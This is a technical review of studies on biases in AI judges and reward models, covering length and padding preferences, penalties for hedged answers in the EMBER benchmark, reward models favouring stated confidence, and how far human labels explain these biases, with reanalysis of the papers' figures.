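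There is also reason to doubt the direction of the human preference. GPT-5.1 agreed with Reddit users on about 30% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. On a general dataset of 27,734 pairs from PRISM, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the same model agreed with people 70% of the time. If the human labels were accidentally swapped, a judge that actually agreed with people on 70% of pairs would appear to agree on 30%.

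Another result from the legal forum would make more sense if the labels were swapped. Reddit users appeared to rate automated replies highly, while GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. With the labels swapped, Reddit users would share GPT-5.1's preference for longer, more formal comments. Wedgwood and colleagues instead treat the low agreement as a real difference between people and the model, which is possible because Reddit votes also reflect humour, timing and the habits of a community. Reading a few dozen pairs alongside their vote counts would show whether the labels were swapped.

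### Two audits of the same judges

Two 2026 audits of more recent judges reach very different conclusions. *Judging the Judges* found large differences between models on padded answers. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no verbosity bias in any of 21 judges, and recommends that developers stop prioritizing it when they check a judge with a standard prompt. Five models appear in both audits.

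| Judge | Padded pairs, minimal prompt | Padded pairs, detailed prompt | Natural pairs, correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 0.0035 |

On the 50 padded pairs, Llama picked the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one (+0.44), which is very unlikely to be chance. Claude picked the shorter answer six more times than the longer one (−0.12) and GPT-4o two more times (−0.04), so neither result is good evidence of a preference for brevity.

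The pairs are also flawed. The expansions averaged 178 words and the originals 64, but in 16 of the 50 pairs the intended expansion was shorter than the original. The audit kept these pairs and counted whichever text was longer, so in nearly a third of the test the longer answer was the original rather than a padded copy.

The prompt made as much difference as the choice of model. The detailed prompt in the table asked for step-by-step analysis and for scores on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The audit ran it with the answers in both orders, and GPT-4o and Claude leaned towards the longer ones. These criteria may have encouraged the preference, because elaboration without new facts can look complete and well reasoned. The same prompt raised Claude's agreement with human labels on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, so a change that increases a judge's agreement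 with people can also make it favour longer answers.

*Reliability without Validity* instead measured the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers. Its pairs are natural answers from MT-Bench, which differ in quality as well as length. A length bias appears weaker in such pairs because a judge will often choose the better answer whatever its length.

Dilution alone can't easily explain the results for Llama. On pairs whose differences in length follow a bell curve, a judge with a score of +0.44 would have a correlation of about 0.35. If length influenced only one verdict in five, and quality, unrelated to length, decided the rest, the correlation would still be about 0.07, more than sixty times the reported 0.0011.

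### How swapping the order can hide a bias

A bookkeeping error could produce correlations near zero whatever the judges preferred. The audit presented every pair in both orders to control for position, so the length difference must change sign when the answers are swapped. For example, a judge that always picks the longer answer might see a pair in which answer X has 300 words and answer Y has 100.

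| Order | First minus second, updated | First minus second, not updated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, then Y | +200 | +200 | First |
| Y, then X | −200 | +200 | Second |

Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer and sees each pair in both orders. If the recorded length difference changes sign when the answers swap places, it correlates perfectly with the judge's verdicts. If it keeps its original sign, the same difference of +200 is matched with one verdict for the first answer and one for the second. The two verdicts cancel out, so the correlation is zero despite the judge's maximal length bias.

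*Reliability without Validity* doesn't explain how it matched the verdicts to the lengths after the swap, so it isn't clear whether this happened. The narrow range of its results is a reason to check. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically move a correlation by about 0.02 in either direction, so the correlations for 21 judges with no preference for length should have varied more than the reported 0.0004 to 0.0103. The judges' chance errors would be partly shared, because they judged the same pairs and often agreed, but the range is still surprisingly narrow.

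This result could be explained by cancellation. Verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed would cancel out, so only those that changed would affect the result. These were about a tenth of the total for the judges whose consistency the audit measured. Chance would typically move each correlation by only about 0.006, close to the size of the reported values.

An earlier version of *Judging the Judges* mistakenly scored verdicts by the position of an answer instead of its length, although the longer answer came first in only 34 of the 50 pairs. In the corrected scores, three of the five models favour longer answers, but the revised version's list of main claims still describes a preference for shorter answers in every model.

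### Whether a correlation near zero is plausible

Human labels are another way to check the near-zero results. The 21 judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the MT-Bench pairs in which people had picked a winner. If those people tended to pick longer answers, the judges should have too, given how often they agreed.

Suppose people picked the longer answer in 60 of 100 such pairs and a judge agreed with them on 84. If the judge disagreed at the same rate whether people chose the longer or the shorter answer, it would pick the longer answer in about 57 pairs. To pick it in only 50, the judge would have to reject 13 of the 60 longer answers that people chose, but only 3 of the 40 shorter ones. That would be a clear bias towards short answers relative to people, and all 21 judges would need a similar one.

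The judges' near-zero correlations are more plausible if human choices on MT-Bench don't depend on length. *Reliability without Validity* doesn't report the correlation between length and the human labels, although it had the labels needed to calculate it. That figure would make the judges' correlations much easier to interpret. If the same calculation on the same pairs gave a positive correlation for humans, that would suggest either that the judges had corrected a human preference for length or that the calculation was wrong.

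*Judging the Judges* has no human baseline for length. Two people compared 30 pairs of answers that differed only in formatting and preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. Having people also compare the pairs in which one answer was padded would have shown whether Llama favors longer answers more than people do.

On present evidence, the padded pairs are a better guide to Llama's length preference than the near-zero correlation. *PRIMEAPE* also found a strong length preference in Llama 3.3 70B, using different answers and human annotators as the baseline. The evidence for Claude and GPT-4o is too weak to show whether they favor length more or less than people do. *Reliability without Validity* disabled or limited the built-in reasoning of several newer judges, so its findings may not hold for those models with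 reasoning turned on.

### Obvious filler and apparent substance

The kind of text added to an answer may explain why other tests produced different results. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (July 2026) tested 15 judges on statements with and without an extra clause that sounded authoritative but had no content. GPT-4o-mini preferred the version with the extra clause in every pair in the preliminary test, but it marked answers down when the added text was obvious filler. The paper concludes that judges reward apparent substance rather than length itself.

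This fits the results of Lukassen and colleagues, whose judges often rejected a better answer once it was padded. A test with clumsy padding could therefore find a bias against length in a judge that favours smoother elaboration. But the added clause in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* sounded authoritative, so some of GPT-4o-mini's preference may have been for confident wording. Testing a clause of the same length in a neutral tone would separate the effect of length from that of confident wording.

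Llama, Qwen, Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini all favoured elaborated statements when they served as judges, and this preference affected the resulting rankings as well as single comparisons. The test was designed so that elaboration and true quality were unrelated, but quality estimates calculated from the judges' verdicts still correlated with elaboration at 0.22 to 0.49.

People and AI judges may respond differently to obvious filler. Goldberg and colleagues' human evaluators gave higher ratings to peer reviews that had been crudely padded. If AI judges mark such padding down, they are less biased toward it than people are, even if they are more biased toward polished elaboration. This is only a hypothesis, because the experiments used different texts and tasks.

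Testing it requires people and AI judges to compare the same padded answers. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) includes a human check that could serve as a model. Six computer science graduate students rated 250 pairs from its verbosity test, three students per pair, on a scale from "much worse" to "much better" than the original. This was to check that the edits hadn't damaged the answers, but the ratings could also serve as a human baseline if the students didn't know which version was the original. Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten pairs come closer to a direct test, since people and AI judges chose between the same two versions.

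### The comparisons side by side

The last column describes the judge's preference for longer answers relative to that of the human raters.

| Study | Raters | Task | Judge's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saito and colleagues | One human label per pair; GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Conversations with an assistant | Larger, though noisy labels may inflate the gap |
| Wu and Aji | Crowdworkers and experts; GPT-4 and Claude-1 | Short correct answers and longer flawed ones | Larger for GPT-4 |
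| Hu and colleagues | 25 people; GPT-4 | Concise and detailed answers to general instructions | About equal |
| Watts and colleagues | Three native speakers per pair; GPT-4 | Questions in ten Indian languages | Slightly smaller, possibly because of majority voting |
| Manakul and colleagues | Voters who read the text; audio models | Spoken answers that voters had called a tie | Larger on these pairs, if the ties were careful |
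| *PRIMEAPE* | Human annotators; several judges | Answers in several languages | Larger on average; slightly smaller for two small models |
| Wedgwood and colleagues | Reddit users; GPT-5.1 | Comments giving academic advice | Reversed, unless the human labels were swapped |
| *Judging the Judges* | Five judges | Padded answers | Unknown: no human baseline for length |
| *Reliability without Validity* | 21 judges | Natural answers from MT-Bench | Unknown: human labels not tested for length |

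## Comparing AI judges with human raters on confidence and hedging

People and AI judges usually have similar biases about length, but they may differ more on hedging. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, AI judges often rejected correct answers that contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure", while people judged correctness about equally well with and without such phrases. But the human test was small, and participants judged only whether answers were correct. When people choose which answer they prefer, they also tend to penalize expressions of doubt.

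### How EMBER adds confidence and doubt

The paper's benchmark, EMBER, adds epistemic markers to answers already known to be right or wrong. It uses the 20 strengtheners and 20 weakeners that models produced most often in Zhou and colleagues' study, in roughly the same proportions. About a third of the strengtheners are "I am confident" or "I am certain", and about a third of the weakeners are "I'm not sure", "I cannot say for certain" or "I cannot provide a definitive answer". GPT-4o inserted the markers, with instructions not to change the meaning, and the researchers checked the results and corrected a few by hand.

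The first part of EMBER has 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to factual questions. The judge sees the question, a reference answer and the chatbot's answer, and marks the chatbot's answer as correct or incorrect. The second part has 823 instructions, each paired with a correct answer and an incorrect one, such as the incorrect answer "5 seconds is equal to 500 milliseconds". The judge must pick the correct answer without a reference. Each answer in a pair can be plain, strengthened or hedged, which gives nine combinations, and the judge sees every pair in both orders.

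### Judging one answer against a reference

The table gives the results for GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong. An unbiased judge would have the same figure for all three wordings.

| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain | Strengthened | Hedged | Wrong answers rejected: plain | Strengthened | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 61.6% | 87.2% |
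| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 91.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (corrected) | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 73.7% | 76.2% |

All five judges accepted right answers most often when the answers were plain and least often when they were hedged. The judges also rejected more wrong answers when those were hedged, so hedging made them stricter in general. Even so, Llama-3-8B accepted 47.8% of the hedged right answers and 12.8% of the hedged wrong ones. Being stricter lowers overall accuracy in this test because most of the answers are right.

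The row for GPT-4 Turbo differs from the paper's main table, which almost certainly contains a misprint. In that table, GPT-4 Turbo accepts more right answers when they are hedged, and the paper's text describes this as an exception to the pattern. An appendix gives the same results separately for two sets of questions. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 84.5% of the 394 plain right answers in one set and 98.0% of the 450 in the other, or 91.7% overall. The main table lists 91.7% as its accuracy on wrong answers, so the columns for right and wrong answers appear to have been swapped. With the columns switched back, hedging lowered GPT-4 Turbo's acceptance of right answers by about three points.

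Some verdicts might change by chance whenever the wording changes. The paper therefore counts changes in each direction:

verdict switch rate = C2I + I2C
change in accuracy = I2C − C2I

When GPT-4o judged GPT-4's right answers, adding weakeners changed 19.4% of its verdicts from correct to incorrect (C2I) and 0.4% from incorrect to correct (I2C). The switch rate was therefore 19.8% and accuracy fell by 19.0 points, a more one-sided shift than random changes would produce.

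Assertiveness bias would make a judge accept more wrong answers when they contain a strengthener such as "I am certain", but there is little sign of this in EMBER. Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo rejected clearly more of GPT-4's wrong answers when these expressed certainty. The largest change in the other direction was Llama-3-70B accepting two more of Bing's 153 wrong answers. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, marked fewer errors in assertive answers. But they had no reference answer to compare with, and the assertive answers they rated differed from the others by more than an added strengthener.

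The size of the bias also depends on which system wrote the answers. Hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of right answers by 19.0 points when GPT-4 had written them, but by only 6.6 when Bing had. For Llama-3-8B, the drops were 47.2 and 25.8 points. A marker might matter less in a longer answer, but the paper doesn't test this.

### Whether the weakeners are only hedges

Some of EMBER's weakeners, such as "I don't know", "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "seems unlikely" and "not be entirely accurate", do more than signal doubt. These four make up about a quarter of all its weakeners. One item begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and then names a character and the actor who plays him. A strict judge could fairly object that this answer contradicts itself.

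If GPT-4o had rejected every answer with one of these four phrases and treated the rest like plain answers, its acceptance rate for right answers would have fallen by about 23 points. It actually fell by 19 points, so these phrases could account for the whole drop. The same rule would explain only about half of Llama-3-8B's drop, so that judge must also have penalised ordinary hedges. The paper doesn't report results for each marker, so it's unclear how much of GPT-4o's drop comes from phrases like "I'm not sure".

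Asking a judge to reason before its verdict doesn't reliably help. The EMBER paper concludes that reasoning made Llama-3-70B more robust, as did a prompt warning that epistemic markers "may be deceiving". Reasoning did help when the judge was given two answers. But when it was given only one, hedging lowered its acceptance of GPT-4's right answers by 3.0 points with the standard prompt, 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with reasoning. Reasoning may have given the judge more opportunity to treat the hedge as a fault.

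### Choosing between two answers

The pairs in the second part of EMBER measure preference more cleanly because each wording appears equally often on the right and the wrong answer, so an unbiased judge would choose each wording 50% of the time. The table gives the share of choices that went to the first wording in each comparison, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Judge | Plain over hedged | Strengthened over hedged | Plain over strengthened |
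|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 74% | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 63% | 56% |
| Llama-3-70B | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 52% | 52% |

All five judges preferred plain answers to strengthened ones and strengthened answers to hedged ones. A preference for longer answers can't explain this order, because the words that strengthen or hedge an answer make it longer than the plain version.

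GPT-4o was among the most biased judges of single answers but among the least biased when choosing the correct answer from a pair. A judge grading a single answer can reject a correct one because it is hedged, but in a pair it can do so only by choosing the wrong answer. GPT-4o could usually identify the wrong answer, since it picked the correct one in 93.3% of the pairs without markers.

Hedges can also make verdicts less stable without favouring either answer. When both answers were hedged, Llama-3-8B changed its verdict in 22.1% of comparisons. The changes nearly cancelled out, so its accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. A leaderboard that averages many comparisons would hardly be affected, but the individual verdicts would be poorer training labels.

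A judge that penalizes "I am certain" can still favor a confident tone. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, for example, GPT-4o-mini always preferred the statement with an empty but authoritative clause. EMBER used model versions from 2024 as judges, so its percentages are a poor guide to how strongly current judges react to a hedge.

### Hedging a stronger model's answers

In most real comparisons, both answers may be right, or neither. The EMBER paper tested the effect of hedging in this situation by having Llama-3-70B compare answers from GPT-4o with answers from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons when neither model's answers contained markers, but only 22.8% when weakeners were added to its own answers.

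Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this is a fall of about 1.6 in GPT-4o's score, more than four times its original lead of 0.35. A model that expressed doubt in every answer could drop well below a weaker model on a leaderboard that used this judge. The effect is much larger than in the pairs with one right answer, where hedging the right one lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 88.5% to 72.0%, because when both answers are acceptable the judge has little else to distinguish them.

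Not all of this change is bias, since a judge may reasonably prefer the plain answer when both are right. The preference is harder to defend when the hedged answer is right and the plain one is wrong, but the win rates don't separate these cases. No human raters judged the same comparisons.

### How people did on the same questions

For its human test, the EMBER paper drew 100 of the 2,000 factual questions at random and recruited nine proficient English speakers through a university's online community. Three judged the plain answers, three the strengthened ones and three the hedged ones. The table compares their accuracy with that of the AI judges on all 2,000 questions. The judges' figures combine right and wrong answers, and the GPT-4 Turbo columns are corrected as before.

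| Rater | Plain | Strengthened | Hedged | Change from plain to hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.0% | −0.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 91.0% | 90.8% | 89.9% | −1.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.6% | 90.1% | 88.8% | −1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 78.6% | 78.8% | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 89.6% | 89.2% | 79.7% | −9.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88.0% | 85.8% | 61.8% | −26.2 |

The paper concludes that people have no bias against epistemic markers. Each human figure comes from 300 judgements, so the difference between 87.3% and 87.0% is a single judgement. If the judgements were independent, the margin of error on that difference would be about ±5 points. People were therefore very probably less affected by hedges than Llama-3-8B, and probably less than GPT-4o. The test is too small to show whether people differed from the other three judges.

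Overall accuracy can also hide a small bias. About 85% of the answers in the benchmark are right, so each group of three people would have made about 255 judgements of right answers and 45 of wrong ones. Suppose hedges led them to reject five more right answers and four more wrong ones. They would make only one fewer correct judgement, although they had become stricter in nine cases. The paper doesn't give separate human figures for right and wrong answers.

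Agreement between the annotators is weak evidence that hedges did have some effect. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, it was 0.79 for plain answers, 0.74 for strengthened ones and 0.68 for hedged ones. Since each group made almost the same number of errors, lower agreement means that its members more often erred on different answers. But each figure comes from only three people, so the difference may just reflect who was in which group.

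### Why these people may have looked unbiased

The human raters' task left little room for bias. Raters were asked to decide whether the candidate answer matched the "golden answer" printed beside it. If the golden answer was "Watson" and "Crick", they only had to look for those names and could skip the words "I am confident" in front of them. The organisers also recommended spending 40 seconds to a minute on each question and warned that people who rushed might lose part of their pay.

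The AI judges had the reference answers too, so access to them doesn't explain why GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B did so much worse with hedged answers. But the result may not apply to raters without a reference, because a confident tone may influence people more when checking takes effort.

Each person also read 100 answers with the same kind of wording, while the AI judges assessed every answer separately. After a few dozen hedged answers, many of which matched the reference, a person could learn that the hedges meant nothing, but a judge could not. Mixing plain, strengthened and hedged answers in each person's list would make the comparison fairer.

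The researchers left the pairs of answers out of the human test because people's knowledge varies and many of the instructions depend on knowledge or common sense. But raters who don't know the answer are the most likely to rely on tone. Testing people on those pairs would give a percentage directly comparable with GPT-4o's 54% and Llama-3-8B's 74%.

### When people choose what they prefer

A person can accept a hedged answer as correct and still prefer an unhedged one. In experiments with 300 users in total, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) found that 69% preferred a confident falsehood to an "I don't know" response. When an answer contained false statements, 61% preferred to see them unmarked rather than marked as false.

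The first result doesn't by itself show a dislike of doubt, because a user who doesn't know that the confident reply is false may reasonably prefer it to no answer. The second result is harder to justify, since the marks give the reader useful information. It agrees with the small penalty for weakeners in Zhou and colleagues' preference labels and the larger penalties Movva and colleagues found for noncommittal answers.

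Expressions of doubt therefore do affect human raters, even if raters can ignore them when checking an answer against a reference. Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues studied only people, so their percentages don't show whether an AI judge would prefer the confident falsehood more or less often. A judge with wide factual knowledge might recognise the falsehood and choose the admission of ignorance more often than people do, even if it also penalised hedges on correct answers more heavily.

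People and AI judges could also disagree because they read the same hedge differently. "I think" might sound fairly sure to a person and doubtful to a judge. *MetaFaith* (2025), a paper on getting models to express their uncertainty accurately, asked several AI judges to score how decisive answers sounded and compared the scores with average human ratings of the hedging phrases in those answers. Scores from the best combination of judge and prompt, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings.

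A correlation of that size means the judge usually ordered the phrases as people did, but with many exceptions. Some of the mismatch may come from the surrounding text, because the judge scored whole answers while people had rated the phrases. The test measures how decisive the judge rates an answer, not whether it prefers that answer. If a judge penalised "I think" more than people do, a study of preference could use such ratings to check whether the judge penalises doubt more heavily or rates the phrase as more doubtful.

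### Reward models and stated confidence

Reward models show a similar preference when an answer states its confidence as a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a test for reward models in which one answer in each pair is labelled as better. They added an instruction to rate confidence from 0 to 10 and ended each answer with a random score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). For example, an answer about how to clean a car ended with "Confidence: 2".

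When two answers differed only in their confidence score, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the higher score, for both the better and the worse answers. When the better answer had a low score and the worse answer a high one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without scores. The preference weakened but persisted when Leng and colleagues removed the instruction about confidence and kept the scores.

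This result is compatible with EMBER's, even though EMBER's judges marked down strengtheners. Leng and colleagues compared high confidence only with low confidence, and EMBER's judges also preferred strengthened answers to hedged ones. EMBER also included plain answers, which its judges preferred to both. The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested likewise ranked plain phrases highest, then certain ones, then hedged ones.

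No people judged the answers that had confidence scores attached, so there is no human rate for comparison. Leng and colleagues point out that the datasets used to train reward models generally contain no confidence scores. The models therefore can't have learned this preference directly from people choosing "Confidence: 9" over "Confidence: 2". They may have generalized from penalizing verbal hedges to penalizing low scores, or they may associate high numbers with good ratings. Replacing "Confidence" with "Doubt" in the labels would help distinguish these explanations.

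Training with such a reward model could make a language model overstate its confidence. Leng and colleagues tested two models before and after training on preferences, one with RLHF and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference labels without a separate reward model. The models' stated confidence on multiple-choice questions varied widely before this training, but most of their scores were near the top of the scale afterwards. This comparison is better controlled than Hosking and colleagues' comparison of two unrelated models, although it covers confidence scores the models were asked to give and not the tone of an ordinary answer.

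### Teaching a reward model when confidence is deserved

Leng and colleagues' first remedy is to give an existing reward model some further training. They make four versions of each labelled pair, by adding a high and a low confidence score to both the chosen and the rejected answer. The reward model then learns to prefer high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one. The loss for each pair is

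loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

If the model gives every answer one extra point for high confidence, the first term of the loss is 0.31 and the second is 1.31. Training therefore reduces the loss mostly by changing how the model scores rejected answers, where high confidence is undeserved.

After the further training, the reward model preferred low confidence on rejected answers, as intended. The training also unintentionally weakened the model's preference for high confidence on chosen answers. The model remained about as good as before at telling chosen answers from rejected ones when neither had a confidence score.

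The second remedy leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

adjusted reward = r + w(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer with its stated confidence removed, m is a running average of recent scores, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w sets the strength of the adjustment and was 2 in the main experiments. If m is 1, the rewards for a good and a poor answer are as follows.

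| Score without confidence | Stated confidence 0.9 | Stated confidence 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (above average) | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 0 (below average) | −0.8 | 0.8 |

High confidence now raises the reward only when the answer is better than average. At this setting, however, the adjusted reward is always m when the stated confidence is 0, so improving the answer doesn't raise the reward. Raising w from 0.5 to 2 generally improved calibration but slightly lowered scores on two tests of general ability, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard.

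### How well the remedies work

Leng and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20. They also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, using the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

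The table shows results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The first three rows of results use the same training algorithm. The second and third also use the same prompts, so they differ only in the reward model. In those two rows, a quarter of the single-turn prompts ask for a confidence score.

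| Training | CommonsenseQA: calibration error | Separation | Accuracy | TruthfulQA: calibration error | Separation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.17 | 0.58 | 76.4% | 0.43 | 0.54 | 46.5% |
| Ordinary reward model, with confidence prompts | 0.22 | 0.51 | 77.5% | 0.55 | 0.52 | 44.1% |
| Retrained reward model | 0.12 | 0.56 | 77.1% | 0.40 | 0.58 | 47.0% |
| Adjusted reward | 0.05 | 0.58 | 77.0% | 0.35 | 0.49 | 44.6% |

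Asking for confidence scores while using the ordinary reward model worsened calibration on both tests, and retraining the reward model improved it. This is good evidence that the reward model's tendency to reward high confidence scores contributes to the trained model's overconfidence.

The gains in separation are less consistent. On TruthfulQA, the adjusted reward gave the lowest calibration error, but the model's confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. A model can reduce its calibration error by becoming less confident about everything. If it is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence, its calibration error is zero, but a reader can't use that confidence to decide which answers to check.

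A DPO version of the first remedy did better on both measures. On TruthfulQA, it reduced a Mistral 7B model's calibration error from 0.29 to 0.10 and raised separation from 0.57 to 0.62. Even then, right answers had higher confidence than wrong ones only a little more often than chance.

Both remedies save the work of checking answers by using existing preference labels or the reward model's own scores to decide which answers deserve confidence. That makes them vulnerable to the human bias they might be expected to correct. If raters chose a wrong answer because it sounded confident, retraining would teach the reward model that high confidence was deserved. Leng and colleagues reduced the number of doubtful labels by keeping only pairs with a large difference in quality scores, where such scores existed. But if confidence also swayed the raters who gave those scores, this filter would keep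 some of the worst mistakes.

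## Finding out whether a judge's bias came from human labels

An AI judge's preference for longer answers may come from human labels, its pretraining text, labels written by another AI model, or a prompt that asks for detail. To tell these sources apart, a researcher has to change one and keep the others fixed.

| Possible source | What to change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Rebalance the labels so that they no longer favour the feature | The bias shrinks |
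| AI-written labels | Have people relabel the same pairs | The bias shrinks |
| Pretraining text | Train different base models on the same labels | The bias differs between base models |
| Judging prompt | Reword the instructions to the same model | The bias changes with the wording |

Many studies change none of these. Some report that a feature correlates with the training labels, which shows only that a model could have learned the bias from them. Others also report that the feature correlates more strongly with the trained model's choices than with the labels. This difference is consistent with amplification, but it could also have another source.

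### People and reward models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people with reward models on five features: length, list formatting (which they call structure), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions per feature, taking those for length, structure and jargon from Chatbot Arena. The questions for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, had to express an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o answered every question and turned each answer into a counterfactual pair with the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues.

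Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged four of the features and had to justify each choice in writing. Three of the researchers judged vagueness because those questions required specialist knowledge.

The study's two main measures are skew, the share of pairs in which a rater picks the version with more of the tested feature, and the miscalibration rate, the share in which a model's choice differs from the human majority's. Four reward models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, compared with 33.7% for people. Across all five features, the reward models' miscalibration rate was 39.4%.

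The 33.7% is 30 of the 89 pairs left after Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped ties and three-way splits. The majority chose the shorter version in the other 59, which would rarely happen by chance. Unlike the evaluators of the padded peer reviews, these people did not show a verbosity bias.

However, the three raters seldom all agreed on a pair. The paper reports an agreement rate of 71.9% for length, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so the raters were unanimous on only 14 of the 89 pairs. If ties were impossible, three people choosing at random would be unanimous on about 22. With labels this noisy, even a good model's choices would often differ from the majority's. The choices of a model that always picked the shorter version would differ from the majority's on 34% of the pairs.

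### Whether this is amplification

The argument for amplification rests on a second analysis, which measured how strongly each feature correlated with the choices of people and of a reward model. The correlation averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the model across the five features. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices than of people's and conclude that standard RLHF turns subtle patterns in the data into misaligned preferences.

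The two correlations have opposite signs. A model that amplified a human correlation of −0.12 would have a more negative one, such as −0.36. On average, people slightly disliked these features and the model favored them, so by the criteria given earlier, the model's bias differs from people's.

The reward models might still have amplified a preference in their training labels, which came from different raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer contained a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the test pairs, the reward models picked the version with a list about as often as people did, and the version with jargon only 47.5% of the time. Neither result suggests that the models amplified a preference in the labels.

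The case is even weaker for length. The paper reports that length correlated with the labels in largely the same way in the training sample as on the test pairs, where people leaned towards the shorter version. So the labels in the sample don't seem to contain a preference for longer versions that a model could have amplified.

Comparing correlations has the same drawback as comparing raw preference rates. A reward model is more consistent than people, so its correlations can be higher even if its preference is no stronger.

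### Who wrote the "human" labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the preferred answers in the training data as chosen by humans. The data came from a collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled from several public datasets, and their paper, *Skywork-Reward*, gives a different account of who judged each part.

| Source of the labels | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
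| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |
| People (the HelpSteer2 dataset) | 7,221 | 9% |
| Listed as people (the WildGuardMix dataset) | 6,709 | 8% |

The four reward models were trained on a later version with about 77,000 pairs. Liu and colleagues had removed some of the pairs that ArmoRM labelled, but this barely changes the shares.

Even the last row is doubtful. According to *WildGuard* (2024), GPT-4 labelled each training answer as harmful or harmless, and as a refusal or not, and people checked a sample of 500. Liu and colleagues then used a rule to turn these labels into preferences, so nobody had to compare the two answers. A refusal beat a compliant answer if the request was harmful, and lost if the request was harmless.

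People therefore judged as few as 9% of the pairs directly. If the sample of 2,500 was random, only about 235 of its labels were human choices, and the 65.5% preference for lists mostly reflects ArmoRM's labels.

Human preferences could still have reached the labels indirectly, through the data used to train ArmoRM. But its developers had tried to remove any preference for length. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe ArmoRM as a model that scores an answer on 19 criteria, including helpfulness and correctness, and combines the scores. Most of the scores correlated strongly with the one for verbosity, so they subtracted a penalty from each:

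adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity score

Each criterion has its own λ, chosen so that the adjusted score has no correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset, UltraFeedback. The correction might not hold on other data. For example, about half the pairs that ArmoRM contributed to the Skywork collection are maths problems, where a longer answer may show more working.

The collection also includes pairs designed to teach reward models not to prefer longer answers. Despite both precautions, the reward models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time. With only 89 pairs, that rate is barely distinguishable from an even split. If the preference is real, it probably came from something other than a simple preference for length in these labels.

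### What retraining can and can't show

Bharadwaj and colleagues then changed the training data with counterfactual data augmentation. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer to the altered rejected one. For length, they made 1,000 altered pairs. How they selected the original pairs is unclear, because their rule counts the longer answer in any pair as having the feature, so almost no pair would qualify.

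Retraining reduced the average miscalibration rate from 39.4% to 32.5% and left scores on RewardBench almost unchanged. The table shows the changes for each feature in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration rate | 95% confidence interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
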